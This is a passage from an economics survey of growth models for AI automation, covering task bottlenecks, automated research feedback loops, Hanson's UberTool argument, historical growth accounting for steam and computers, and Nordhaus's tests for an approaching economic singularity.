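The last two rows assume that every task costs the same at the start. The difference between the columns hardly matters for software, but for near-complete automation it matters more than almost anything else, and discussions of weak links often overlook it. An accountant can retrain as a baker, but that takes time, and her office is poorly suited to baking. The true gain should lie between the two columns and move towards the larger figure as people and capital adjust.

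These are still one-off gains, so their effect on growth depends on how fast they arrive. A 3.6-fold rise in output produces average growth of 30% a year only if it happens within five years, while a 72-fold rise could take 16 years. The 19% gain from cognitive work would not reach the 30% threshold even if it all came in a single year.

Infinite productivity is also an optimistic assumption. Erdil and Besiroglu calculate that all the world's computing hardware in 2023 could have run at most 100 million simulated workers, fewer than the US workforce. They point out that if AI adds at most nine times the existing input to any task, output can rise at most tenfold, even if machines can do every task.

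Aghion and colleagues apply the same reasoning to superintelligence, which they imagine as an AI that improves itself until its cognitive ability is unlimited. They conclude that its direct effect on production might still be modest because physical tasks remain essential. For output to explode as well, the AI would have to find ways to make physical work vastly more productive.

### Whether any tasks remain

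Growth after the initial jump depends on the tasks that machines have not taken over. If people always have to do some tasks, growth settles at the rate at which people get better at them. Everything else becomes so cheap that nearly all spending goes to the remaining tasks, and further improvements to the machines add almost nothing. This is Baumol's cost disease, named after the economist William Baumol, who observed that sectors with slow productivity growth take up a rising share of the economy. Jones concludes that growth will not accelerate until machines can do the vast majority of weak-link tasks.

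The outcome changes completely if machines can do every task by some definite date. Then σ no longer limits growth, because investment can expand all tasks together, and the economy follows Y = AK. Aghion and colleagues add steady technological progress at a rate g:

growth = g + saving rate × A − depreciation

The growth rate rises with A, without limit. This is their "Type I" explosion, but it can be very gradual. With g at 1%, a saving rate of 20%, depreciation of 5% and A starting at 0.4, growth starts at 4% a year and takes about 145 years to reach 30%. If people save half of output, growth starts at 16% and reaches 30% in 53 years.

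Full automation does not guarantee even this, because A can keep rising only if technology improves every essential task. Computers have become about 10^11 times faster since the Second World War, while power plants have improved modestly and are approaching thermodynamic limits. An economy run entirely by machines could therefore have a fixed A and grow at a constant 3%, limited by the essential tasks that improve least.

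In an intermediate case, the share of tasks left to people shrinks towards zero but never reaches it. If machines take over 1% of the remaining tasks each year, the same number of people can concentrate on fewer tasks, so each of those tasks gets more labour. With σ at 0.5, this alone keeps output growing at 2% a year. In a simulation by Aghion and colleagues with that growth rate, labour still earns about two-thirds of all income in the long run, although its share of tasks is close to zero, because the few jobs left to people are essential and expensive. Such an economy would automate rapidly for centuries while growth remained steady and income shares stable.

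Reaching 30% growth this way would require automating 15% of the remaining tasks every year. Someone would also have to build the machines to do them, so growth couldn't exceed the rate that saving and the productivity of capital would allow in a fully automated economy.

### Bottleneck work and the physical world

In *We Won't be Missed*, Restrepo (2025) describes an economy in which machines eventually do all the work that matters for growth. He defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as knowing how to do every kind of valuable work with a finite amount of computing resources (compute), and he assumes that compute grows without limit.

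Restrepo divides work into bottleneck and supplementary work. Bottleneck work, such as food production, energy and logistics, has to expand for the economy to keep growing, or else the price of that work rises without limit. Supplementary work, such as hospitality, crafts and literature, does not hold growth back. He suspects that academic economics is supplementary too.

He proves that machines eventually take over all bottleneck work. If only people did one bottleneck task while the rest of the economy expanded, the price of that task would keep rising until even a very expensive machine was worth running. Apart from a limited contribution from people, output is then proportional to compute. A person can earn no more than the cost of the compute that would replace her. Total wages can still be higher than before AGI, but labour's share of income falls to zero.

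Output then grows as fast as compute, so growth keeps accelerating only if the growth of compute does. Restrepo adds machines that do science, which makes output grow faster than compute by a constant factor, and still finds no singularity without an explosion in compute.

This is the Y = AK economy again, with compute as the only capital. Restrepo takes the growth of compute as given, whereas an actual economy would have to produce the chips, power stations and buildings it requires. He handles physical work by assuming that computers can control whatever machinery they need and, where necessary, by letting "compute" include energy, so the model doesn't represent robots, mines and roads separately. His result therefore shows what happens once AI has improved capital broadly, but not whether it will.

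Thompson, Lashkari and Maghzian (2025) make a related criticism in *Discussion*, their conference response to Restrepo's paper. Restrepo assumes that doubling compute and labour doubles output. If production also needs something that neither can readily make, such as rare earth minerals, growth may run into a limit even with AGI. To restore his result, they write, AI would have to replace materials, space and energy as well as people. But they also argue that his definition of AGI is stricter than necessary, because output could grow without limit if machines could do a large enough set of tasks, even if they couldn't do others, such as athletics.

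Bara (2025), in *Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model*, focuses on physical tasks. Moravec's paradox is the observation that machines do well at much of what people find hard, such as mathematics, but do poorly at things people do without thinking, such as picking up an egg. Bara keeps Restrepo's framework but assumes that at least one essential physical task is never automated. Workers who do such tasks then keep a positive share of income, and the economy's growth rate becomes a weighted average of the growth rates of compute and physical labour, where physical labour grows with both the number of workers and their productivity. If the weights are equal, compute grows by 20% a year, and a fixed physical workforce becomes 2% more productive each year, the economy grows by 11% a year.

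That figure is probably too high, because Bara's growth formula sets the elasticity of substitution between cognitive and physical work at 1. If it were below 1, physical workers would end up with nearly all income and growth would fall towards 2%.

Bara also gives an example in which machines can do physical work but need far more compute for it than for cognitive work. They take over cognitive work after about 12 years and physical work after 92. Physical work takes so long to automate because Bara assumes it needs ten million times as much compute, which is the top of the range of estimates he cites. At the bottom of that range, a hundred times as much, machines would take over physical work after about 35 years.

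### The assumptions that decide the result

When automation is incomplete, these models differ mainly in the value of σ. Jones and Tonetti choose 0.3, the average in a survey of published estimates by Gechert and colleagues. They also cite other recent studies that find values between 0.4 and 0.7, while Erdil and Besiroglu use a range of 0.45 to 0.87. These estimates all measure how easily capital as a whole replaces labour as a whole. Jones and Tonetti argue that σ between individual tasks must be lower, because the published estimates include firms' ability to shift more tasks to machines when labour becomes expensive.

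They also point to computers, whose share of US business income has dropped from about 4.3% to 3.0% since 2000, even though computing power has grown enormously. An elasticity below 1 implies such a fall, because prices drop faster than use expands. This is evidence of weak links in the economy so far. But nobody has estimated σ in an economy where machines do nine-tenths of the work, and by then firms might have reorganised production to need less of whatever remained scarce.

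In models where machines replace all labour, growth depends mainly on how fast the price of the machines is assumed to fall, and chip trends support a wide range of assumptions. Thompson and colleagues report that the performance per dollar of ordinary microprocessors improved by 48% a year between 1994 and 2004 but only 8% a year between 2008 and 2013. At 8%, Hanson's formula gives growth of about 13% a year. The chips used for AI have kept improving for longer, and if their price halves every two and a half years, as Erdil and Besiroglu assumed, the formula gives growth of 37% a year.

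Firms won't necessarily replace workers as chips get cheaper. Thompson and colleagues cite a study estimating that, for many tasks computer vision could already do, human workers would remain cheaper for decades even if the cost of automation halved every year.

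## Growth models with automated research: whether a few sectors could be enough

The models so far speed up growth by letting machines do nearly all the work in the economy. Automated research might achieve the same with much less automation. An AI that only designed chips and wrote AI software would not directly improve an oven, a van or a sewer, but it could make AI workers plentiful enough to find better designs for all three. The return on the worst project would then eventually rise, even though AI had at first improved only a small part of the capital stock. Whether this works depends on how much new technology each round of research yields and how much of the research still has to wait for people.

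### What research effort yields

Economists describe research with an idea production function, which turns effort into better technology:

dA/dt = cR^λ A^(1−b)

Here A is the level of technology, R is research effort and c is a constant. The exponent λ is at most 1 and accounts for duplicated work, since two teams that chase the same idea achieve less than twice as much as one. The exponent b measures how much harder ideas get to find as technology advances. Dividing both sides by A gives a growth rate of cR^λ/A^b. If the number of researchers stays fixed, R stays the same while A rises, so growth slows.

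The return to research, λ/b, is the number of times technology doubles in the long run for each doubling of research effort. Bloom and colleagues' figures imply a return of 0.32 for the whole US economy, which is the value in Erdil and Besiroglu's model, and about 5 for computer chips. Chip research also needed more and more people, but each doubling of effort led to about five doublings of computing power.

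Now let A be the efficiency of AI software, and suppose that AI does all the research on it. Doubling A lets twice as many AI researchers run on the same chips, so research effort grows in proportion to A. If we ignore duplication, progress accelerates only when the return to research is above 1. With a return of 1.2, doubling the total amount of research ever done makes the software 2.3 times as efficient, and each doubling takes less time than the last. With a return of 0.8, the software becomes only 1.7 times as efficient, each doubling takes longer, and growth fades.

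That is the condition for a single technology on a fixed stock of chips. In a whole economy, several weaker loops can add up.

### Sectors that improve one another

*When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* combines these loops in one model. Better chips and better software both increase the number of AI workers. These workers do part of the research on chips, software and everything else, as well as part of ordinary production. The extra output pays for more chips. If the loops together are strong enough to overcome diminishing returns to research, growth becomes explosive, which in this model means that the growth rate keeps rising.

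Davidson, Halperin and colleagues explain in *Supercharging AI into explosive growth*, a summary for general readers, that the model needs only labour's share of income, the returns to research in each technology, and the share of tasks that AI performs in each sector. With returns estimated from past data, growth becomes explosive once AI performs 13% of the tasks in every sector. At 8%, the long-run growth rate doubles.

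A rough version of the calculation shows how the threshold can be so low. Suppose that AI does a fraction f of the work in every sector, labour earns two-thirds of income, and the return to software research is 1. Then let the number of AI workers rise by 1%. In ordinary production, total labour input rises by f%. Output at first rises by two-thirds of that, but the extra output pays for more ovens and vans until the full increase is f%. If spending on chips keeps pace with output, the number of AI workers rises by f% again. The other loops work through research:

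| What the additional AI workers do | Further increase in AI workers |
|---|---|
| Ordinary production | f% |
| Research on general productivity | 0.5 × f% |
| Research on chips | 5 × f% |
| Research on AI software | f% |

The increases add up to 7.5 × f%. Once f passes about 13%, the sum is more than 1%, so every increase in AI workers leads to a larger one. Below this threshold, the loops still amplify growth. When f is about 7%, each increase leads to another half as large, so the total (1 + 1/2 + 1/4 + ...) is twice the original increase. This 7% is close to the published figure of 8% for doubling the growth rate.

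Chip research accounts for two-thirds of the total. If people continued to do all of it, AI would have to perform 40% of the tasks in the other sectors to reach the threshold. If the return to chip research were 2 instead of 5, the threshold would be 22%. The estimate of 5 comes from decades when engineers kept shrinking transistors. The slowdown in ordinary microprocessors after 2004 is some reason to doubt that the return is still that high.

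According to Davidson and colleagues, automating a task in hardware research contributes about ten times as much to explosive growth as automating one in the production of final goods. But the rough calculation gives a ratio of five for that comparison. The ratio is ten when hardware research is compared with research on general productivity, which may be the comparison they meant. In either case, hardware research has the largest effect.

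In this model, automating a few sectors can be enough to set off an acceleration in AI. Automating a little over 20% of chip research would do it, even if people did all other work. But if AI workers did only chip research, the output of bread and houses would not change. The effect on the wider economy depends on how much other work AI workers can do.

One of the paper's simulations fully automates software research and 5% of tasks everywhere else, and it reaches a singularity within six years. In the rough calculation, the loops then add up to about 1.3, which is above the threshold. But with AI performing only 5% of the tasks outside software research, doubling the number of AI workers raises output by only about 5%, even after other capital has caught up. For output to grow 30% a year, the number of AI workers would have to double about five times a year.

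Recent trends are not very far below that. Davidson and colleagues cite estimates that the world's stock of AI computing power has doubled every seven months since 2022, and that the computation needed to train an AI model to a given level of performance has fallen by about two-thirds a year since 2012. If both trends applied to AI workers, their number would double a little more than three times a year. In the growth model, output would then grow by nearly 19% a year once AI performed 5% of all tasks. Such a small share of tasks has such a large effect because of one assumption about how tasks combine.

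### What bottlenecks do to the loop

The benchmark model uses a Cobb-Douglas production function, which has an elasticity of substitution of exactly 1, so a task keeps the same share of total costs however cheap it becomes. If AI multiplies the number of accountants a millionfold, the additional accounting can always make up for a shortage of bakers. The model therefore excludes bottlenecks by assumption, as Davidson and colleagues acknowledge.

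If the elasticity of substitution between tasks is 0.5, infinitely productive AI in 13% of tasks raises output by 15% under the weak-link formula, or by 32% if all the displaced workers and equipment move to other tasks. The same limit applies within each research field. The first few rounds of the loop still increase output and speed up research, but the gains run out once AI workers are so abundant that adding more hardly helps.

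Davidson and colleagues call this "endogenous dampening" and think such bottlenecks matter, but they reply that growth can still be explosive if AI takes over new tasks fast enough. With bottlenecks, growth would not keep accelerating if automation stopped at 13%. AI would have to continue taking over the remaining tasks, so the speed of automation matters more than any fixed threshold.

In *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, Tadepalli (2026) asks whether better software alone could keep AI research accelerating, and how fast the software would have to improve, if the number of human researchers and the stock of chips stayed fixed. Simple models of research treat the quality and quantity of researchers as interchangeable, which implies that enough first-year computer science students could do better work than one of the field's best researchers. Tadepalli instead separates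 capability, the share of research tasks that AI can do at all, from efficiency, the amount of work that a given stock of chips can do on those tasks.

Progress keeps accelerating only if the returns to research on both AI efficiency and AI capability are above 1. If only efficiency improves, the number of AI programmers grows, but progress is eventually limited by the tasks that people still do. If only capability improves, the same number of AI researchers must cover more tasks.

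Tadepalli estimates the return on efficiency by comparing growth in AI efficiency with growth in research effort, measured by research staff at the leading laboratories. AI systems have been getting about 2.5 times as efficient each year at a fixed task, while staff has grown about 2.4-fold a year. Dividing the logarithm of the first figure by the logarithm of the second gives a return of 1.07.

Capability is harder to measure because nobody has a complete list of AI research tasks. Tadepalli uses the time horizon measured by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems. A model's time horizon is the length of task it can complete with a 50% success rate, measured by how long a skilled person would take. Since 2023 it has doubled about every 131 days. From the lengths of the 96 tasks in METR's tests, he estimates that each doubling lets AI do 60% of the work that only people could do before.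 He attributes 46% of the growth in the horizon to better software and the rest to more computing power. On these figures, better software alone removes about 69% of the remaining human-only work each year. With an elasticity between research tasks of 0.61, the loop needs only 29%. The return on capability is 3.45, well above 1.

This estimate assumes that a task's length determines whether AI can do it, and that work in a laboratory resembles METR's software and research tasks. Deciding which experiment to run may take an experienced researcher ten minutes and still be beyond an AI system that can write code for days. If many research tasks are like that, the work that only humans can do will shrink more slowly than the time horizon suggests.

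The return on efficiency is so close to 1 that small changes in the data reverse the conclusion. Tadepalli ran 200,000 simulations, varying the uncertain inputs, and both returns were above 1 in 49% of them. He warns that this is not the probability of an intelligence explosion, because the data are too weak to support one. Efficiency was the lower of the two returns in 80% of the simulations, which is a firmer result. He also lists published estimates of the return to software research in several fields, whose central values range from 0.83 for computer chess to 1.89 for language models.

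A return just above 1 would also produce a very slow acceleration. In Tadepalli's model, a return of 1.07 means that, in the long run, the speed of progress would double only after AI became at least 40,000 times as efficient. His pooled figure includes evidence from training, but the measure closest to what his model requires is the fall in the computation needed to run an AI model at a fixed level of performance. That measure alone gives a return of 1.36, with which the speed of progress could double after a 14-fold improvement. The data are much too uncertain to show whether the acceleration would be nearly imperceptible or dramatic.

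Three omissions limit the result further. The model leaves out the computing power that researchers need to run experiments, which Tadepalli considers one of the biggest potential bottlenecks. It treats an AI with better judgement than any human researcher as simply more efficient. It also always leaves at least one research task to humans, so it cannot show what would happen under full automation. The first omission makes an explosion look easier than it might be, and the other two could make it look harder.

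### Data as another loop

Production could also improve AI without researchers. In *Data-Driven Automation* (Farboodi, Koh and Xia, 2026), doing a task produces data about it, and machines get better at the task as the data accumulate. Each loaf a baker makes, for example, adds a little to the data a baking robot can learn from. Machines take over a task once they can do it more cheaply than people.

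If the stock of machines stays fixed, this process can start quickly but becomes very slow. The share of tasks left to people follows a power law in time. Under a simple power law, if the share halved between year 10 and year 20, it would halve again by year 40 and again by year 80. Machines could do many of the remaining tasks, but only at a higher cost than people.

Farboodi and colleagues also examine an economy where a core of sectors, such as software, learn a lot from one another's data while the other sectors learn little from them. Automation in the core can then delay automation elsewhere. As machines in the core become more productive, using them elsewhere means giving up more output, so capital stays in the core. Stronger links within the core can lengthen the delay, so progress in a few sectors may not soon spread to the rest. But even weak links eventually lead to almost complete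 automation, as long as a chain of links connects every pair of tasks.

The outcome changes when the stock of machines can grow. More machines produce more output and therefore more data, the data make machines more productive, and the extra output pays for more machines. Data also never wear out in the model. Suppose that output is Y = AK and that data raise A in proportion to Y^ω, where ω is a small positive number. Growth is at least the saving rate times A, minus depreciation, so it speeds up as output rises. Once depreciation is relatively small, this is the equation for a finite-time singularity from the start of the subject, with ω in place of e. Farboodi and colleagues prove that output can become infinite at a finite date even if each additional piece of data helps much less than the one before.

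The proof allows the date to be centuries away if ω is small. More importantly for Hanson's condition, the model assumes that machines can do any task with enough data, and the version with a growing capital stock treats all tasks alike. In the model, data about plumbing will eventually make robots good plumbers, and no task depends on land or ore. The model therefore assumes the breadth that Hanson wanted someone to demonstrate.

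### UberTool and the reply

Hanson had objected to arguments of this kind in a 2008 blog post, *Fund UberTool?*. He imagined a company, UberTool, that has found a set of tools that improve one another. It plans to keep the improvements to itself until the tools are good enough to take over the world economy, and it asks an investor for money.

Tools that improve one another are common. Machine tools make parts for better machine tools, and Chan and colleagues give the example of computer chips, which run the software that engineers use to design better chips. Hanson argued that bursts of mutual improvement usually run out quickly. By his count, no more than three in human history were large and lasting enough to substantially change the world economy's growth rate. An investor should therefore ask for strong evidence that UberTool's set of tools will be another exception.

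The reply is that earlier tools helped the people who improved them, while AI could replace those people. A better lathe makes a machinist more productive but doesn't increase the number of machinists. If AI can do a researcher's whole job, better software and more chips directly increase R in the idea production function. Copies of the same AI researcher could also work on batteries, ovens and medicines, a wider range of problems than machine tools or chip-design software could ever address.

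Chip design shows why the reply may not be enough. Software has long done work that engineers once did by hand, such as laying out circuits, and it runs on the chips it helps to design. Yet Bloom and colleagues found that doubling the density of transistors on a chip came to require more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. If this feedback loop had been strong enough, chip research should have needed fewer people, but the tasks that software didn't take over needed more and more.

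AI research would not follow this pattern if the work left to people shrank fast enough, which is Tadepalli's condition on capability. A long list of tasks that AI can already do would not show whether this condition is met, since a similar list could have been made for chip-design software.

### Measurements of the loop so far

Laboratories have begun to publish figures on how much of their own research AI does, but each uses a different measure. Favaro and Wright (2026) report in Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* that Claude models, under human supervision, led less than 1% of the company's AI research and development in February 2026 and 26% in August. According to Tadepalli, they divided the work into 378 categories, weighted each by the staff time spent on it, and rated how far AI had automated it.

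Anthropic reported these figures itself and used its own models to make the ratings. It published only totals, without the tasks or their individual ratings, so outsiders cannot check them. The 26% figure also does not mean that Anthropic has passed the 13% threshold, because that threshold applies to every sector of the economy at once and assumes no bottlenecks, while the index covers one kind of research at one company.

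Combining the index with Tadepalli's model gives an upper limit on the gain in research capacity. Suppose that Claude could do 26% of the research infinitely fast and that people moved to the remaining 74%. Research capacity would then be about 2.2 times what people could achieve alone if the elasticity between tasks were 0.61, and about 1.5 times if it were 0.3. The actual gain should be smaller because Claude is not infinitely fast. This is consistent with Anthropic's finding in September 2026, also self-reported, that it had seen no sustained twofold acceleration.

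The share of work that Claude did not lead fell from about 99% to 74% in six months, equivalent to a fall of 44% a year. If 46% of that came from better software, as Tadepalli assumes for the time horizon, the return on capability would be about 0.8 instead of 3.45. Capability would then improve too slowly to sustain an acceleration. This comparison is crude because it uses only two dates. Leading a piece of work is also a stricter test than being able to do it, and automation may have been much faster at the end of the six months than at the beginning. But the comparison suggests that the capability condition may be less secure than the results from METR's tests imply.

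*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026), by Tom Cunningham and colleagues, distinguishes a feedback loop from self-sustaining acceleration. A feedback loop exists whenever a system's output later becomes an input, and AI has long had such loops. Acceleration is self-sustaining only if AI systems can keep speeding up progress without any growth in human labour, training compute or other outside inputs. A shortage of people, computing power or data can break the loop, although higher output may pay for more computing power and data.

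Anthropic's index is evidence that a loop exists and is getting stronger. It cannot establish that the loop would sustain itself, because inputs from outside the loop also grew. Laboratories were hiring quickly and buying far more computing power while AI took over more of the research, and the published totals do not separate these effects.

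## The historical record: earlier technologies and growth accounting

Machines have been taking over human work for more than two centuries, so economists can measure how much earlier technologies added to growth and check whether any improved capital as broadly as Hanson's condition requires.

### Steam, electricity and computers

Growth accounting calculates each kind of capital's contribution to growth by multiplying its share of national income by its growth rate. British steam engines earned about 2.2% of national income between 1870 and 1910, and steam power per worker grew by 3.9% a year. The extra engines therefore raised output per worker by about 0.09% a year. *Steam as a General Purpose Technology* (Crafts, 2003) adds the saving from cheaper power to this figure. At constant prices, a horsepower of steam cost a mill £7.90 a year in 1870 and £4.00 in 1910. Across all the engines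 running in 1910, this saving came to 1.8% of GDP, or about 0.05% a year over the four decades.

He did the same for railways and compared the totals with Oliner and Sichel's estimates for American computers, software and telecoms equipment:

| Technology and period | Points added to annual growth in labour productivity |
|---|---|
| Steam and railways, Britain, 1760–1800 | 0.01 |
| 1800–1830 | 0.02 |
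| 1830–1850 | 0.20 |
| 1850–1870 | 0.38 |
| 1870–1910 | 0.21 |
| Computers, United States, 1974–1990 | 0.68 |
| 1991–1995 | 0.87 |
| 1996–2001 | 1.79 |

Steam took about 80 years to have much effect. James Watt patented his engine in 1769, but in 1830 steam supplied no more power than water did, and steam engines made up only about 1.5% of Britain's capital stock. Early engines burned so much coal that waterwheels remained the better choice for many businesses. High-pressure engines burned much less coal, but textile mills could not run them economically until better boilers appeared in the 1840s. Even in 1870, mines and cotton mills used almost half of all steam power, while farms and most services other than transport used hardly any.

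Electricity gave American growth its main boost about 40 years after the first commercial power stations opened. Its effect was larger than steam's, partly because factory owners could reorganise their buildings once they no longer depended on a central steam engine. But even electrification did not lift US growth above its usual 2% for long.

Computers raised productivity faster than either. In the late 1990s they accounted for almost three-quarters of American productivity growth, which was then 2.4% a year. The economist Robert Solow had complained in 1987 that he could see the computer age everywhere except in the productivity statistics. Crafts (2001), in *The Solow Productivity Paradox in Historical Perspective*, suggested that the real puzzle was why economists had expected so much so soon.

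These figures leave out some benefits, such as steam power making it easier for industry to gather in large towns. They also don't show how fast the economy would have grown without the technology, because people would have invested their savings in something else. Computers may have displaced some other investment in the United States, where the contribution from all other capital fell from 0.36 points a year in 1974–1990 to 0.17 in 1996–2001 as investment in computers rose. Even so, the best result in the table is less than two points a year, and it lasted only a few years.

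### Cheap computers and expensive buildings

Computing has improved more than any other input in the record. *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?* (Nordhaus, 2017) estimates that the cost of a standard computation fell by an average of 53% a year between 1940 and 2014. Yet Jones and Tonetti found that even the dot-com boom raised computers' share of US business income only from about 3.7% to 4.3%, and that the share then fell to 3.0%.

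Firms' use of computers grew enormously, but not enough to offset the drop in prices, so the share fell. If the price of computing drops by 30% and firms use 30% more of it, they spend 9% less.

A small share also limits how much further improvement can raise growth. With a share of 3%, the amount of computing in use would have to grow about 24-fold every year to add ten percentage points to growth. This assumes the share stays constant, but such a rapid increase in computing would probably push it down further.

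Other capital did not become cheaper in the same way. Marginal Revolution's *Building more will boost labor's share* (2025) reproduces the abstract of a study of 16 advanced countries over two centuries, which reports that since 1980 machinery has become cheaper in real terms and more plentiful, while buildings have become more expensive and their share of capital has declined. Suppose a new bakery costs as much to build as to equip. If equipment gets 3% cheaper in a year while construction gets 1% more expensive, the whole bakery gets only 1% cheaper. Hanson thought this kind of uneven progress would leave the return on the worst project almost unchanged.

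### The much longer record

Two per cent growth is very fast by the standards of earlier history. Hanson later described the history of world output as a series of eras, each with its own steady growth rate. In his account, output doubled roughly every 250,000 years among hunter-gatherers, every 900 years among farmers and every 15 years in the industrial era. The change from farming to industry therefore made growth about 60 times as fast. Another speed-up of that size would make output double every three months, or grow sixteenfold in a year.

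Two such transitions are a very small sample from which to predict a third. The record also fits Davidson's account, in which feedback between population and ideas sped up growth continuously and AI could restart the process. If growth instead came in separate eras, the past gives no particular reason to think that AI will start the next one.

Ancient data can hardly settle which reading is right. For most of this period nobody counted the world's population or measured its output, so researchers estimate output by multiplying rough population figures by an assumed income per person close to subsistence. Published estimates of world population in 10,000 BC range from about one million to ten million. If the population in the year 1 was 200 million, the low estimate implies average population growth of 0.053% a year and the high estimate 0.030%. A curve that fits these figures well may therefore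 largely reflect the assumptions used to produce them.

Historians have also misjudged growth when they had much better records. In the figures Crafts uses, British TFP growth averaged only 0.3% a year between 1780 and 1831, whereas an older estimate had it rising to 1.3% between 1800 and 1830. Total output growth rose from 0.6% a year in 1760–1780 to 1.7% over the next half-century and 2.4% in 1831–1873. The best-documented acceleration in history took about a century, and steam never added more than 0.4 percentage points a year to growth. Industry eventually improved most kinds of capital, but through thousands of separate inventions, which resembles Hanson's expectation that technologies would have to meet his condition together.

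### Nordhaus's tests for an approaching singularity

Another acceleration might show up in economic statistics before growth became very fast. Nordhaus built a model to identify the signs. It divides the inputs to production into information capital, which improves rapidly, and everything else, which he treats as labour. If the elasticity of substitution between them is above 1, information capital gradually comes to dominate production, and growth rises without limit.

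In his example, the elasticity is 1.25, the number of workers stays constant and capital becomes 10% more productive each year. Growth looks ordinary for decades, then rises sharply after about 70 years. By year 80, wages are tripling annually, even though workers receive almost none of total income.

Nordhaus first checked whether consumers might produce a milder acceleration by shifting their spending towards goods that were rapidly getting cheaper. In US data on 89 categories of spending since 1929, the shift went slightly the other way and slowed growth by about 0.1 points a year. He then applied six tests to production:

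| Sign of an approaching singularity | US evidence | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Capital replaces labour easily (elasticity above 1) | Too close to 1 to tell | Ambiguous |
| Productivity growth is rising | It peaked in the 1950s and TFP growth was 1.0% a year in 2000–2014 | Negative |
| Capital's share of income is rising | Up almost half a point a year since 2000 | Positive |
| Capital is growing ever faster relative to output | The ratio has fallen slowly since 1960 | Negative |
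| Information capital is a growing part of all capital | Yes, though the share of computers themselves has fallen | Positive |
| Productivity is surging outside the computer industry, which would reveal gains that official data miss | No broad surge | Negative |

For the two positive tests, he extended the trends to estimate when growth might pass 20% a year. In his model, that happens once capital receives about 80% of income. At the pace since 2000, capital's share would reach that level in 2100, give or take 20 years. Information capital would take more than a century to reach 80%.

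The rise in capital's share is more worrying than the distant date suggests. Under the elasticity in Nordhaus's example, if capital received 40% of income and its effective amount grew 15% a year, the share would rise by about 0.7 points a year, not far above the measured rise of almost 0.5 points. But capital's share can rise for other reasons. Nordhaus warns that housing and measurement errors may account for much of the increase, and the study of 16 countries attributes part of it to scarce, expensive buildings. A shortage of buildings would count as a positive result in his test even though it would make a singularity less likely.

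The elasticity test has a different weakness, because the elasticity may change as automation spreads. In the model by Farboodi and colleagues, capital and labour can be complements while the set of automated tasks is fixed, but capital can still come to dominate production as machines take over more tasks. An elasticity measured beforehand would not predict this shift.

The six tests are also not independent pieces of evidence. One contributor to *Are we approaching the singularity?*, an Effective Altruism Forum discussion, grouped them into two kinds and counted both as evidence against a singularity soon. The contributor would still have put the chance of one by 2100 at somewhat less than half, based on such economic arguments alone. Hanson was more dismissive of Nordhaus's first version, noting in *Failed Singularity Model* on Overcoming Bias that four of its six predictions had the wrong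 sign.

The Stanford Digital Economy Lab now updates indicators of this kind every month in *Tracking the economic singularity*. The 1 July 2026 edition found "no decisive evidence of transformation at present". The lab also warns that positive readings would not prove that explosive growth was coming. Negative readings do not rule it out either, because growth in Nordhaus's example is unremarkable for most of the 70 years before it explodes.

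### How much past growth came from automation

Jones and Tonetti used the historical record to measure automation directly. In their task model, productivity rises when machines get better at their tasks, people get better at theirs, or something else, such as better products, raises output in general.

Automating a task brings no gain at first. A baker buys a mixer as soon as it costs no more than kneading by hand, so in that year she saves almost nothing. She benefits later, because mixers keep improving while her arms do not. If mixers improve 3.6% a year faster than people, they gain a twofold advantage in 20 years. Jones and Tonetti express this as

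TFP growth = general gains + human improvement + capital share × (machine improvement − human improvement)

Official US statistics show that TFP growth in private business averaged 1.2% a year between 1950 and 2023, and that the capital share averaged 35%. They do not measure how many tasks machines had taken over, so Jones and Tonetti used ChatGPT's Deep Research tool to estimate this. The tool drew up lists of at least a hundred essential tasks that already existed in the 1950s and that people could in principle perform, then estimated how much of each task machines did in different years. By these estimates, machines did 33% of tasks in private business in 1950, 55% in 1975, 72% in 2000 and 81% in 2023. The share left to people shrank by about 1.7% a year.

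The next step separates improvement in workers from the effect of their covering fewer tasks. With an elasticity between tasks, σ, of 0.3, concentrating labour on fewer tasks should by itself raise measured labour productivity by 1.7/(1 − 0.3), or about 2.4% a year. It actually rose 2.3% a year, which leaves roughly −0.1% for human improvement and general gains combined, so all TFP growth must come from machine improvement. Because machines account for only 35% of costs, they must have improved at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people.

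This calculation gives a minimum because Jones and Tonetti assume that firms tend to automate the tasks with the highest labour costs first. They defend this assumption with Moravec's paradox, since the work that people find slow and difficult is also the work on which firms can save the most labour.

They then asked what would have happened if firms had automated no more tasks after 1950. Machines would have kept improving, but only at the same third of all tasks, which would have become so cheap that they hardly mattered. By 2023, capital's share of income would have been close to zero instead of 42%, and 87% of TFP growth would have disappeared. TFP actually grew by a factor of about 2.4 over the period, but without further automation it would have grown by only 12%.

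The result supports Hanson's emphasis on breadth, since continued growth depended on machines spreading to new tasks as well as improving at old ones. It also shows that machines can take over many more tasks without growth accelerating. The share of tasks done by machines rose from a third to four-fifths while growth stayed near 2%. Over the same period, the overall productivity of capital fell by about 1% a year because firms spread their equipment over more tasks.

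The 87% figure depends on how automation is defined. It credits automation with every improvement in machines' performance of a task after they took it over. If only the gain at the moment of switching counts, automation contributed nothing. Markus' Academy's *Past Automation and Future AI* (2026), a summary of a talk the economists gave a month earlier, gives the figure as "around half". The 87% figure also assumes that machines would have improved just as fast if nobody could use them for anything new, which is doubtful because new uses help pay for better machines.

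### How much depends on ChatGPT's estimates

Jones and Tonetti call their use of ChatGPT "heroic", and their own checks show why:

| Assumption | Minimum lead of machines over people, points a year | TFP growth lost without automation after 1950 |
|---|---|---|
| σ = 0.1 | 2.2 | 57% |
| σ = 0.3 (main case) | 3.6 | 87% |
| σ = 0.5 | 6.2 | 134% |
| σ = 0.3, automation half as fast | 0.1 | Not reported |

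(A loss above 100% means that TFP would have fallen.)

If automation was half as fast as ChatGPT estimated, the minimum drops from 3.6 points to 0.1. Machines might still have improved much faster than people, but the data would no longer show it, and better workers or general gains could explain most of the growth.

The lists may overestimate automation because they include only tasks that existed at the start of the period, so they omit new kinds of human work, such as repairing computers. Jones and Tonetti treat new work as a new way of doing an old task, but if much of it is additional, the share of tasks left to people has fallen more slowly than the lists suggest. Jones and Tonetti plan to refine their instructions to ChatGPT and repeat the exercise many times, which would test its consistency but not its accuracy.

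The value of σ is also an assumption, but the conclusion that machines improved faster than people holds for all three values in the table. That conclusion is therefore less sensitive to σ than to the speed of automation.

### Two simulations of the future

To look ahead, Jones and Tonetti added a research feedback loop to the model, in which new ideas improve machines much more than they improve people, and ran it with two sets of numbers.

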